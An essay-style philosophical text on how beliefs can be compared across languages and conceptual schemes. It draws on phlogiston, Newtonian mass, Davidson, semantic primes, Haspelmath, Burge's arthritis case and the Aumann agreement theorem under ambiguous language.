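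This makes many comparisons easy. If Priestley assigns a probability of 0.95 to the statement about the candle and we assign 0.99 to the same statement in terms of oxygen, we differ by 0.04. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Kitcher accepted that the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's oxygen theory at first fitted the evidence about equally well, and thought new evidence in the 1780s decided between them. Chemists on both sides must have been able to describe much of that evidence in terms the other side understood.

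But a translation that changes with the occasion can break Priestley's reasoning. He could argue that this jar contains dephlogisticated air, that dephlogisticated air has given up its phlogiston, and that the jar therefore contains air that has given up its phlogiston. The argument is valid in his language. If we translate the term as "oxygen" in the first premise and by its description in the second, the two premises no longer concern the same thing and the conclusion doesn't follow. Guerdjikova and colleagues treat an agent's implications as part of the agent's beliefs, and by that standard the translation has lost Priestley's belief that he was dealing with one substance throughout. Kuhn's position is similar. He accepted that modern chemists can say what the old terms applied to in various cases, but denied that this amounts to translating them.

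Kitcher also needs a way to decide which reading applies to which utterance. Choosing "oxygen" whenever it makes Priestley right would apply the principle of charity again, with the same bias towards agreement. Looking at what Priestley meant to talk about is better, but it can't settle how to read a remark such as "the dephlogisticated air in this jar has lost its phlogiston". He meant both the gas in the jar and air without phlogiston, and he didn't distinguish them because he thought they were the same. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a referent for every utterance. It matters less for comparing beliefs, since we reject that remark on either reading.

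### Newton's mass

Newton's "mass" raises a different problem, because it seems to have two modern counterparts on the same occasion. Physicists can define a rest mass m, which is the same at any speed, and a relativistic mass M, which grows with speed. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, gives the relation between them as

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 0.6c, M is 1.25 times m. At the speed of an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so no measurement in Newton's time could have separated them.

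Newton's definition of mass doesn't distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass. In the passage that *most famous equation* (2013) quotes, he defines mass as a quantity of matter that arises from density and volume jointly, which leaves open whether density depends on speed. Kuhn concluded in 1962 that Newton's term and Einstein's refer to different things. Hartry Field took another view in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newton's word referred to, and that it partially referred to both. Field called this partial denotation.

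Under Field's rule, a Newtonian sentence is true if it is true on both readings of "mass", false if it is false on both, and otherwise has no determinate truth value. Each reading has to apply throughout the sentence. The rule resembles inner and outer translation, with "true on both readings" as the stricter standard and "true on at least one" as the looser one.

| Newtonian sentence | Rest mass | Relativistic mass | Verdict |
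|---|---|---|---|
| Of two bodies moving at the same velocity, the one with more mass has more momentum | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | None |
| A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | True | False | None |
| The mass of a pair of bodies is the sum of their masses | False | True | None |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass doesn't depend on speed | False | False | False |
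| Force is always mass times acceleration | False | False | False |

At 0.6c, a body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. Its momentum is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, in units of kilograms times c, whereas multiplying its rest mass by its velocity gives only 0.60. The physicist Strassler likewise notes that momentum still equals mass times velocity in Einstein's theory if "mass" means relativistic mass.

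For the fourth sentence, suppose two such bodies approach each other, each at 0.6c. Their relativistic masses add up to 2.5 kg, which is the relativistic mass of the pair. Their rest masses add up to only 2 kg, but the rest mass of the pair is 2.5 kg because it includes the energy of their motion.

Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration fails when we push a moving body in the direction it is already going, whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. At 60% of the speed of light, the force needed is 1.25³, or about 1.95, times rest mass times acceleration, which is about 1.56 times relativistic mass times acceleration.

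The second and third sentences have no verdict, but the fifth, which joins them with "and", is false. Joining them with "or" would give a sentence that is true on both readings. We therefore can't work out the verdict on a Newtonian's theory by judging its laws one at a time.

Suppose a Newtonian assigns probability 0.99 to each of the two laws and 0.98 to both together. We accept relativity and are practically certain whether each law is true on each reading of "mass". Our probability for "momentum is mass times velocity" differs from his by 0.01 if he means relativistic mass and by 0.99 if he means rest mass. For the two laws together, we differ by 0.98 whichever he means. We therefore have a large disagreement with him, but we can't assign it to one law or the other.

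One objection is that relativistic mass isn't a serious candidate. Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass alone, and Strassler warns that treating relativity as Newton's theory plus relativistic mass leads to many mistakes. Physicists have also argued over how to translate a letter by Einstein on the subject. Petkov objects to a common English version in which Einstein recommends rest mass "instead of" relativistic mass. He cites another translator who says that the German word *daneben* means "besides". Even in that translator's version, Einstein calls it improper to speak of the relativistic mass M.

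This leaves open what Newton's word "mass" referred to. Relativistic mass is the body's total energy divided by c², which exists whatever physicists call it. Someone who follows Lewis could argue that rest mass is the more natural property and that Newton was referring to it all along. "Momentum is mass times velocity" would then be false and the law of constant mass true. This position is coherent, but it relies on a view about natural properties, since nothing Newton said or measured favours it.

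Field's verdicts also depend on current physics. A historian in 1850 had only one candidate for "mass" and would have seen no translation problem. If later physicists divide rest mass into two quantities, some of the verdicts in the table may no longer hold.

### Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes

In Kuhn's later work, translation fails only for small groups of terms. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that it makes no sense to suppose, as some writers have, that there could be entire ways of thinking that nobody could put into our language. He identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so people have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. He asks what could show that something was a language if we couldn't translate any significant part of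 it.

Davidson believes that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is also evidence that it isn't speech. He doesn't want to assume this, because that would just make translatability part of the definition of a language. In support, he says that speaking requires a great many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and that we probably couldn't attribute these to someone whose words we couldn't translate. He admits that this connection needs more explanation.

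Davidson also considers a chain of languages in which we might translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians might translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He replies that we would have to know that the Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

In his main argument, he examines what people mean when they describe a conceptual scheme without mentioning translation. One idea is that a scheme organises the world or our experience. But we can organise only something that has parts. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts, but an instruction to organise the closet itself without its contents would be baffling. If two languages organise the same objects, both can pick out those objects, so we can translate a good deal between them.

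The other idea is that a scheme fits experience. Davidson takes this to mean that its sentences agree with all possible evidence, which he thinks adds nothing to saying that they are true. A scheme entirely different from ours would then be a language that is largely true but untranslatable. Davidson checks whether we understand that description by using the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. The test requires a theory to state when each sentence is true by translating it. For example, "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. Davidson concludes that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

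### Must a language be translatable into ours?

One reply draws on Kuhn's distinction between learning a language and translating it. An English speaker who grew up among Saturnians and learned Plutonian from them would know that it was a language because she spoke it, even if she could never put it into English. Davidson could answer that her English now includes the Plutonian words, so she can translate it. Kuhn would object that she has to keep the two vocabularies apart, as philosophers do with "green" and "grue", because mixing them would give her conflicting expectations about the same things.

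Much depends on what counts as our language. If it means English as it now stands, translatability is a poor test of whether something is a language. The same test in 1700 would have ruled out the language of modern physicists, because the English of the time couldn't express quantum mechanics. If it means English with anything its speakers could learn to say, Davidson's conclusion is much more plausible, but Kuhn can accept it, because he never claimed that anyone spoke a language we couldn't learn.

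We can also have good evidence that something is language before we can translate it. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script of ancient Crete, but scholars don't doubt that it is writing. The example also supports Davidson, because part of their evidence is that they can read the numerals and recognise a word that introduces totals, though they can't translate the rest. So a little translation can be enough to identify a language. This doesn't give Davidson's opponents all they need, but it is less translation than he sometimes seems to require.

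Davidson's use of Tarski is the weakest step in his argument. Tarski's test requires a translation into the language in which someone states the theory of truth, and that need not be English. A Plutonian could state the theory for Plutonian in Plutonian, just as we can state in English that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. We couldn't understand the Plutonian's theory, so we couldn't say which Plutonian sentences are true, but it wouldn't follow that it makes no sense to suppose that some are.

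A different scheme doesn't have to be largely true, either. Kuhn was later concerned with which statements people can make at all in a given vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that "planets orbit the sun" is incoherent in Ptolemy's vocabulary, where the Sun is itself a planet. An astronomer who lacks the concepts to consider the statement has no credence in it, rather than a low one. Davidson's division of sentences into true and false leaves out this difference.

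### What the argument leaves of partial failure

Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally. A language may have a predicate that no predicate in another language matches, and we can explain the mismatch because we can translate most of what surrounds it. Kuhn's 1983 account describes failures of this kind, so his view is closer to Davidson's than their reputations suggest.

They still disagree about what a local failure of translation shows. Davidson holds that here, as with the woman who calls emeralds "blue", nothing can force us to call a difference one of concepts rather than belief. He infers that partial failures don't give solid meaning to the idea of different schemes either.

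That inference is too strong. Whether we say Newton held a false belief about rest mass or a different one about relativistic mass may be partly a matter of convenience, as Davidson says, but on either reading Newton lacked a distinction that modern physicists make, and we can say what it is. The same is true of English speakers and the two Swedish words for grandmother. A missing distinction is a difference in conceptual basis, and we can establish it without first deciding which of the speaker's sentences express false beliefs and which use words in an unfamiliar sense.

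## Natural language as a common basis

We can say that Newton lacked the distinction between rest mass and relativistic mass because modern English has a phrase for each. In most comparisons of beliefs, someone similarly restates both belief states in the same terms, which usually come from a natural language.

Using a single language for all comparisons also saves work when there are many agents. Direct translation between every pair of n languages takes n(n − 1) maps, because each language needs a map into each of the others. If each language instead has one map into a separate hub language and one back, 2n maps are enough. With three languages, both arrangements take six maps. With 24, the number of official languages in the European Union, direct translation takes 552 maps and a hub takes 48.

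*Ontological Mediation* (Campbell, Chalupsky and Shapiro, 1995) describes two ways for computer knowledge bases to share their contents. Designers can build every program to use one standard language, or give each program a mediator that translates between the program's own language and a language all mediators share. A standard language makes communication easy, but it limits every program to "a predetermined lowest common denominator".

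That denominator can be very low. The dollar trader and the yuan trader shared boundaries at $30, $60 and $90. Suppose a third trader thinks in steps of $8. None of the shared boundaries is a multiple of 8, so between $0 and $120 the only propositions all three traders can express are the tautology and the contradiction. A hub that lost nothing would need every boundary that any of them draws, which gives 28 blocks, up from 16 for the first two traders. Whenever a trader with new boundaries joins, either the hub must grow or some of that trader's distinctions will be lost in translation.

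### What gets through English

Danish has the same two words for grandmothers as Swedish, *mormor* and *farmor*, so a direct translation is exact. If we go through English and translate word by word, *mormor* becomes "grandmother". The second translator can safely use the general Danish word, *bedstemor*, but it leaves out the side of the family.

The second translator may instead guess, which can create the appearance of a disagreement where there is none. Astrid, who speaks Swedish, gives 0.5 to a visit from *mormor* alone and 0.1 to a visit from *farmor* alone. Bent, a Dane, has exactly the same credences. In the English translation, Astrid gives 0.6 to a visit from "exactly one grandmother". If the second translator writes *farmor*, Bent will read that she gives 0.6 to a visit from *farmor* alone. He gives that 0.1, so they seem to differ by 0.5. With the cautious translation, *bedstemor*,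 they would seem to agree, but so would Astrid and a Dane with the opposite expectations, because this translation can hide a disagreement even though it can't create one.

The translator is at fault here, since English has the phrase "mother's mother". A hub permanently loses a distinction only if it can't express that distinction at any length. Natural languages are attractive hubs because their speakers can build new phrases, but people often don't notice that they need one. The forum post *Talk English, Think Something Else* describes a pub conversation in which one person said that a certain structure of computation "causes" consciousness. He meant that "consciousness" is a label for certain computational structures, but his listener thought he meant that the structure produces consciousness as a further effect. Both could have stated the difference in English, but neither had a reason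 to until the conversation went wrong.

Someone also has to map each vocabulary into the hub. Campbell and his co-authors began work on a program that asks a user questions about an unfamiliar noun to find its place in WordNet, a large database of English words grouped by meaning. In their informal trials, users almost had to know in advance how WordNet classified the neighbouring words, or the questions misled them. Users still had to do most of the work of understanding both vocabularies.

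### Sentences as a scale for beliefs

Davidson compared describing someone else's beliefs in our own language to measurement. Rogonyan (2016), in *Measuring the Mental*, explains that when we say a stone weighs two kilograms, we relate the stone to the number 2 without supposing that the number is somewhere in the stone. Similarly, "Galileo thinks that the Earth moves" relates Galileo to an English sentence, which he need never have heard. The sentence identifies his state of mind, as the number identifies the stone's weight.

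Numbers can represent weights because their structures match. If one stone is heavier than a second and the second is heavier than a third, the first is heavier than the third, and the numbers are ordered in the same way. Weights also add up when we put stones together, whereas temperatures don't add up when we mix water, so we use addition only for weights. For beliefs, the useful structure is logical. "The Earth moves and the Moon moves" implies "the Earth moves", and someone who believes the first normally believes the second.

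*Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) traces the idea to Churchland, Field, Stalnaker and Dennett, as well as Davidson, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Others later worked it out in detail, including Matthews in *The Measure of Mind*. He treats a report of a belief as locating the person's state in a "linguistically-defined measurement space", much as "80 kilos" locates a mass on a scale. He also distinguishes the state from the sentence that represents it. On his view, we can't infer that a belief has parts corresponding to the words of the report, any more than we can infer from "80" that a mass has digits.

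Green (1999), in *Attitude Ascription's Affinity to Measurement*, draws the more radical conclusion that if reporting beliefs is like measuring, then belief and desire are themselves artefacts of the system of representation we have chosen. The example of the two gamblers who always choose the same bets, although one has a credence of 0.5 in rain and the other 0.2, suggests how this might be so. A system that recorded only their choices would give them the same entry, and the difference would appear only when we split each entry into a belief and a desire.

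### Looking for the conversion formula

Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are related by F = 1.8C + 32. We can use this formula to separate facts about temperature from facts about the scale. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. On both scales, the difference between the second and third temperatures is twice the difference between the first and second, so that is a fact about the temperatures. But 20 is twice 10, while 68 is 1.36 times 50, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale.

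Davidson thought rival translation manuals were like rival measurement scales. Both can be right because what matters is what they have in common, which according to Rogonyan is the sentence's place in the pattern formed by all the speaker's sentences. A rule for converting one manual into another while preserving that pattern would then correspond to the formula for converting between scales.

Such a rule needn't be unique. A Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer read 0 and 32 in freezing water, and 100 and 212 in boiling water. Because the relation between the scales is linear, these two points determine the conversion formula. But a few observation sentences shared by two speakers don't determine how to translate the rest of what they say. Requiring the translation to preserve structure isn't enough either, since all eight ways of matching Ann's numbers with Bo's cells preserve the whole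 structure of their game.

A change of scale also applies to everything we are comparing. If one room is at 18 degrees Celsius and another at 21, they are at 64.4 and 69.8 degrees Fahrenheit, and the second room is warmer on either scale. The foreign people's sentence about space was different. One manual put them 0.05 away from us and the other 0.85, because we changed the manual for their sentence but kept describing our own belief as "space is curved", which is like reading one room in Fahrenheit and the other in Celsius.

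Davidson could reply that we should redescribe our own belief to match, which would bring the difference back to 0.05. But we can only tell that the two changes match if we already know which of our sentences corresponds to which of theirs, which is what we wanted to learn from the common language. We can compare the temperatures of two rooms by carrying one thermometer from the first to the second. The nearest equivalent for beliefs is an interpreter who speaks both languages, but Quine argued that two such interpreters could translate differently.

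Rogonyan discusses a different objection, from the philosopher Tim Crane, to comparing beliefs with weights. A bag of sugar weighs 2.2 pounds or one kilogram, and neither number is essential to its weight. Likewise, an English and a French sentence can identify the same belief. But Crane held that the proposition believed is essential to the belief, just as having a particular father is essential to being that man's son, so a belief with a different proposition would be a different belief. Rogonyan replies that the analogy with weight concerns the descriptions we choose, and that a son may equally be described as someone's first-born or heir. This reply doesn't remove the difficulty. Those descriptions are interchangeable only if they pick out the same person, so we still need an account of what two descriptions of a belief both pick out. Even if Crane is right, we can only say which proposition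 someone believes by using a sentence of some language.

Davidson admitted that sentences are an untidy scale for measuring beliefs. Rogonyan reports that he called them "overdesigned", meaning that they have more features than we need for tracking beliefs. Their logic can also require more consistency than people's beliefs have. If one stone were heavier than a second, and the second heavier than a third, but the first were not heavier than the third, we would conclude that we weren't measuring weight. But people often contradict themselves, and we still say what they believe.

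### What a dog believes

The measurement view looks promising for believers without language. A stone can weigh two kilograms without containing any numbers, so perhaps a dog can believe that a bone is under the hedge without having the word "bone". In 1979 the philosopher Stephen Stich raised the difficulty that the dog doesn't know that bones come from skeletons and may be unable to tell a real bone from a good imitation. "Bone" therefore seems the wrong word for what the dog has in mind, and no other English word looks better. Yet the dog's behaviour is easiest to explain if it has beliefs.

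Davidson discussed a similar case in a 1982 essay, using an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog barks up the oak, and we say it thinks the cat is there. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but Davidson thought we had no good way to say whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. He also doubted that the dog could think of anything as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

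Experiments could answer some of these questions. If the dog digs equally hard for a bone and for a rubber toy that smells of marrow, "something that smells of marrow is under the hedge" fits its behaviour better than "a bone is under the hedge". The phrase only has to be true in the situations that the dog treats alike, just as "mother's mother" only has to be true of the women whom a Swede calls *mormor*. It can therefore fit even if, as Stich could object, the dog doesn't know what marrow is either. Where no phrase fits exactly, the inner and outer translations still give limits, so a poor fit with English is only weak evidence that the dog has no beliefs.

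Davidson's main argument, which doesn't depend on fit, is that a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief, including the idea that a belief may be false. For example, someone who expects a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised because he notices that he was wrong. In the introduction to *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001), he writes that only creatures in communication with others can have the concept of objective truth, which he thought all thinking that involves beliefs required. He admits there that his reasons for tying thought so closely to language are nothing like a proof.

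They do seem to require too much. A dog that hears the cat in the maple and runs over to the tree has corrected a mistake, and it isn't clear why the dog must also think of it as a mistake. Davidson is more persuasive when he says that we have no vocabulary for the stages between an infant's mind and that of a child who speaks. If so, "believes" and "doesn't believe" may both be misleading descriptions of a one-year-old, and English would be a poor basis for comparing her with her parents.

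### Words that every language might share

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who denied that Warlpiri has a word for colour, has tried to find a common basis that favours no particular language. With Cliff Goddard and others, she has drawn up a list of about 65 "semantic primes", including the meanings of "someone", "want", "know", "good", "because" and "before". She holds that nobody can define them in simpler terms and that every language has an exact equivalent for each. If she is right, any two people share these concepts, and we can compare their other concepts by paraphrasing them in primes.

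The primes can express more than their number suggests. A rough paraphrase of "mother" is "someone inside whose body this other someone was for some time before". Applying it twice gives *mormor* without any kinship term. The paraphrase also shows how hard it is to be exact. It leaves out adoptive mothers, but Swedish children call an adoptive mother's mother *mormor* too.

In 2005 Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no number words and no words for quantities such as "all". This challenges the list of semantic primes, which includes "one", "two" and "all". Other linguists dispute his analysis, so Pirahã is not yet a clear counterexample.

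A more general worry is how a researcher would recognise an exact equivalent of a prime in another language. Spanish *querer* covers both wanting a thing and loving a person. A defender of the primes can say that the word has two meanings, one of which is exactly "want". That is reasonable for Spanish, but if a researcher may divide any foreign word into senses until one matches, no language could fail the test. The translator would then be assuming exact equivalence, just as a translator who follows the principle of charity assumes agreement. The list of primes would still be a sensible place to begin, since words like "someone" and "before" probably cause fewer misunderstandings than "phlogiston".

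### Concepts that belong to no language

Linguists have the same problem when they compare grammars. Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, proposes to solve it without shared categories. He argues that each language has its own categories, and that linguists should compare languages using "comparative concepts" that they define for the purpose. Neither speakers nor anyone describing a single language needs these concepts, which can be more or less useful but not right or wrong.

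For example, he defines a dative case as a marker whose uses include marking the recipient with verbs like "give", provided that the language marks the thing given differently. The Russian Dative fits this definition, and so does the Finnish Allative, despite its name. The Dative-Accusative of Nivkh, a language of the Russian Far East, doesn't, because it never marks recipients. Linguists can use the definition to test claims such as "the dative marker is never shorter than the accusative marker". Two cases that fit it may still differ in every other respect.

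Categories in different languages can also overlap without either containing the other. Spanish speakers use their Future tense for probability as well as for the future, but not for habits. Speakers of Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus, use theirs for the future and for habits, but not for probability. Haspelmath counts both as future tenses for purposes of comparison, but denies that they are the same category. Comparing words across languages likewise requires a somewhat arbitrary list of standard meanings. One word may match several meanings on the list, and one meaning may match several words in the same language.

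Whether linguists find a category in a language can depend on how they define it. Nordlinger and Sadler found tense on nouns in many languages, including Guaraní, a language of Paraguay. Tonhauser denied that Guaraní has it. Haspelmath points out that they defined tense differently. Nordlinger and Sadler included any marker that affects the time at which the word it attaches to is understood to apply. Tonhauser added several conditions, including that the marker must not express a change of state. Haspelmath concludes that the two sides don't really conflict and that both definitions were productive.

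Applied to beliefs, this would mean choosing a statement that suits the comparison, even if it is not natural in either agent's language. "A later-born son of the same parents will inherit" could be used to compare an English speaker with a Javanese speaker, though neither language has a single word for a younger brother. But people have no credence in a statement that uses distinctions they lack, whereas a language can have a grammatical case that marks recipients even if its speakers have never thought about recipients. A small child who knows only that two old women come on Sundays has no credence about her mother's mother, even if the concept is useful to us. Haspelmath later wrote that claims across languages concern the phenomena of languages, not their incommensurable systems. A comparison of beliefs on the same principle would cover what people expect and do in given situations, but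 little of how they think about those situations.

Haspelmath's critics doubt that comparative concepts are as special as he says. Reiner, in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, argues that they are just the crosslinguistic categories Haspelmath rejects. Lander and Arkadiev (2016) argue that they need not be independent of the categories of particular languages. *Theories of language, language comparison, and grammatical description* (2021) attributes the inconclusive debate to formal flaws that Haspelmath's informal style conceals. If Reiner is right, it may make sense to ask which definition of tense is correct, as Lewis would ask which properties are natural. But linguists would still need a way to find out. Until they have one, the advice to publish the definition with the result holds on either view.

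### Adding new words

A language that serves as a common basis can change its vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words are a poor basis for describing what AI systems represent, and that researchers should coin new ones. They assume that people and machines have different concepts. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Researchers extracted patterns from it that were new to human players and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

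A familiar word can make a machine's category seem more familiar than it is, just as a careless bilingual dictionary can with a foreign concept. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activity matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and his co-authors would give it a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

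They consider the objection that we already have all the words we need, because we can describe any new concept at length. They accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions stifle communication. Without the word "house", we would have to explain what a house is every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but if a phrase already expresses the concept, a new word for it is only a convenience, like an English word for "father's elder brother". A new word extends our conceptual basis only if no combination of our existing words expresses the concept.

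Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only the list of numbers that represents it. The training data are requests containing the word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, its behaviour is unchanged whenever a user leaves the word out.

Two of their three words express human concepts. One replaces "ensure" in requests for answers of a given length. In their test, Gemma, a Google language model, never met the length limits when asked in ordinary English, and met them much more often with the new word. The other word asks for variety. Asked in English to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses found a randomly chosen number only about 20 per cent of the time. Ten random guesses would find it 69 per cent of the time. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.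 These results show that a model can follow a trained word more reliably than an English instruction, but English could already express both concepts.

The third word is more relevant to the argument. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word, a kind of "good", on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when they asked for one that was extremely good in this sense. It refused when they asked for one that was extremely not good, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. Across 50 samples of each kind, the average score was 3.8 out of 5 for "good" requests and 3.2 for "not good" ones.

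We can use this word before we can define it, much as Kuhn's students learn "force" and "mass" from examples. If it gives us a new concept, someone who has learned it should be able to predict which of two unseen answers Gemma would score higher, and do so better than someone relying on "effusive" and "not a refusal". Hewitt and his co-authors tested whether the word changed Gemma's answers, but not whether people could learn to apply it.

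## Disagreement when the words are shared but the meanings are not

We learn most words from other people, often imperfectly. Someone who misunderstands a word may have the usual concept but be mistaken about it, or may have a different concept under the same name. We need to know which before we can say how much that person's beliefs differ from anyone else's.

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued that a speaker can have the usual concept while only half understanding the word. He imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, for example that stiff joints are a symptom. The patient tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

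Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body, sensations and habits of speech, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. There he has no beliefs about arthritis, because no word he knows means arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may be true. Burge concludes that what people believe depends partly on how those around them use words.

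Suppose the patient has a credence of 0.9 in "I have arthritis in my thigh". His actual doctor gives it 0, so they differ by 0.9. A doctor in the other community might give it 0.8, a difference of only 0.1, although nothing inside the patient has changed. If Burge is right, we can't compare two people's beliefs by examining only those two people.

McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, holds that the argument falls far short of showing what philosophers on both sides of the debate have claimed for it. The patient's reaction to the doctor does leave room for doubt. He gives up his belief rather than explaining that he meant something else, which suggests that he was using the common concept all along. But a man with a private concept of arthritis might do the same to avoid confusing his doctor in future. As with the woman who calls emeralds "blue", we can attribute an odd meaning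 to him instead of an odd belief.

### Dalton's atoms

The chemist John Dalton believed that atoms are indivisible, and an educated person today believes that they aren't. Verdejo argues in *Understanding and disagreement in belief ascription* that many theories of concepts can't account for this apparent disagreement. He wants a theory on which both people really have a concept of an atom, are thinking about the same kind of object, understand it differently, and disagree.

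If every difference in understanding made a different concept, Dalton and the modern reader would have different thoughts, and it would be unclear how one could contradict the other. Verdejo argues that it isn't enough for them to refer to the same particles, because two beliefs can contradict each other at the level of reference without there being a disagreement. Someone who doesn't know that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus can believe that Hesperus is Hesperus and that Hesperus isn't Phosphorus. Judged only by what they refer to, these beliefs contradict each other, but we wouldn't say that this person disagrees with himself.

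Another proposal is that people disagree only if each can also identify what the other believes. Verdejo objects that Dalton could hardly have identified the beliefs of someone not yet born, and that if the modern reader disagrees with Dalton, Dalton must also disagree with the reader.

Verdejo's solution is to record concepts and understandings separately. Dalton and the modern reader have the same concept of an atom, so their beliefs contradict each other. A separate function, U, maps each person and concept to how that person understands the concept, for instance what they are willing to apply it to. U(Dalton, atom) differs from U(modern reader, atom).

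This works well as bookkeeping, but it doesn't tell us how different two understandings can be before they are understandings of different concepts. Letting the history of the word decide has odd results. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". After physicists learned to split Dalton's particles, they could have given them another name and kept "atom" for whatever turned out to be indivisible. We would then have no reason to say that Dalton was wrong to call atoms indivisible, even though his beliefs would have been the same. It seems better to base the disagreement on something that later naming can't change. Dalton thought that nothing could split the smallest particles of gold, and we think that something can.

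### Aumann's theorem and its unstated assumption

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same credences can't "agree to disagree". His result depends on everyone interpreting sentences alike.

Suppose Ruth and Omar have the same prior, meaning the same credences before receiving any private information. Each then learns something and updates by the rules of probability. Both know how the information each receives depends on the state of the world. They may well end up with different credences in rain, but according to the theorem, those different credences can't be common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

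To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ruth's credence in rain is 0.7 and Omar's is 0.5. In every state of the world consistent with what is common knowledge, Ruth's credence is 0.7, whatever she has learned, so her average credence over these states, weighted by the prior, is also 0.7. This average is the prior probability of rain given that one of these states is the actual one. The same reasoning for Omar gives 0.5. Since they have the same prior, the two probabilities must be equal, which is a contradiction.

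The theorem puzzles economists because people trade shares all the time, apparently knowing that they disagree about the value. The usual explanation is that traders start with different priors. In the firm sale that Heifetz and colleagues describe, the explanation is instead that each side has never thought of a possibility the other has in mind.

Halpern and Kets (2012) offer another explanation in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*. The proof treats "the prior probability of rain" as a single number, but if Ruth counts drizzle as rain and Omar doesn't, there are two. In their model, whether a sentence is true depends on the person as well as the state. Each person has an interpretation, which assigns to every basic sentence the set of states in which that person would call it true. Standard models are the special case in which everyone has the same interpretation.

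The simplest example has one state. Ruth and Omar are standing in the same drizzle and know everything about it. They have the same prior, because each gives the only state a probability of 1. Ruth counts drizzle as rain and Omar does not, so Ruth is certain that "it is raining" and Omar is certain that "it is not raining". Each knows how the other uses the word, so their difference is also common belief (which is like common knowledge, but requires certainty rather than truth). They have agreed to disagree, though they have the same beliefs about the drops of water.

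### Noticing the ambiguity

In that example, Ruth works out what Omar believes about "rain" by using Omar's interpretation. People often fail to do this because they don't realise that anyone could interpret the word differently. Halpern and Kets represent such people by having Ruth use her own interpretation even for Omar's beliefs. She then thinks it is common belief that it is raining, while Omar thinks it is common belief that it isn't, and neither thinks they disagree.

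Halpern and Kets prove that a form of Aumann's conclusion still holds. Given a common prior, people who don't notice the ambiguity never believe that they have agreed to disagree. This can't last long in a conversation, though. If Omar says that it isn't raining, Ruth has to conclude that he is joking, that he hasn't looked, or that he means something else by "raining".

An ambiguous message can give different information to people who hear the same words. Aumann argued in 1987 that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Suppose Ruth and Omar hear the announcement "A red car has left the garage", but draw the line between red and orange in different places. If neither notices this difference, each updates on a different set of cars. They may end up with different credences about which car left, while each assumes that the other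 agrees about every sentence.

(Halpern and Kets state the result about sentences more strongly, as an equality between the two people's actual credences. That can't be right in general. If we add a message that tells Ruth and Omar nothing to the one-state example, their credences in "it is raining" are still 1 and 0.)

If both know about the ambiguity, and it is common belief that each has received the message in their own sense, the result is reversed. They now have the same credences about which car left, but they may still give different credences to a sentence such as "An old car left", because they may also differ over what counts as old.

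### How much disagreement a small ambiguity allows

In the one-state example, two people can disagree completely only if they also disagree completely about how to use the word. Halpern and Kets also prove a bound for milder cases. Suppose two people have a common prior, and the states in which they interpret a sentence differently have a total prior probability of at most ε. Then, if b′ is greater than b + ε, it can't be common belief that one person's credence in the sentence is below b while the other's is above b′.

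For example, if ε is 0.05, it cannot be common belief that Ruth's credence in rain is below 0.60 and Omar's is above 0.70. If it were, then by Aumann's averaging argument, the prior probability of what Ruth calls rain would be below 0.60, and that of what Omar calls rain would be above 0.70. The states that only Omar counts as rain would then have a prior probability of more than 0.10, but all the states they classify differently have a total prior probability of at most 0.05.

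Suppose Ruth and Omar share a prior that gives 0.60 to proper rain, 0.05 to drizzle and 0.35 to a dry day, and neither has any further information. If Ruth counts drizzle as rain and Omar doesn't, her credence in rain is 0.65 and his is 0.60. Both can know that their credences differ by 0.05 because they use the word "rain" differently.

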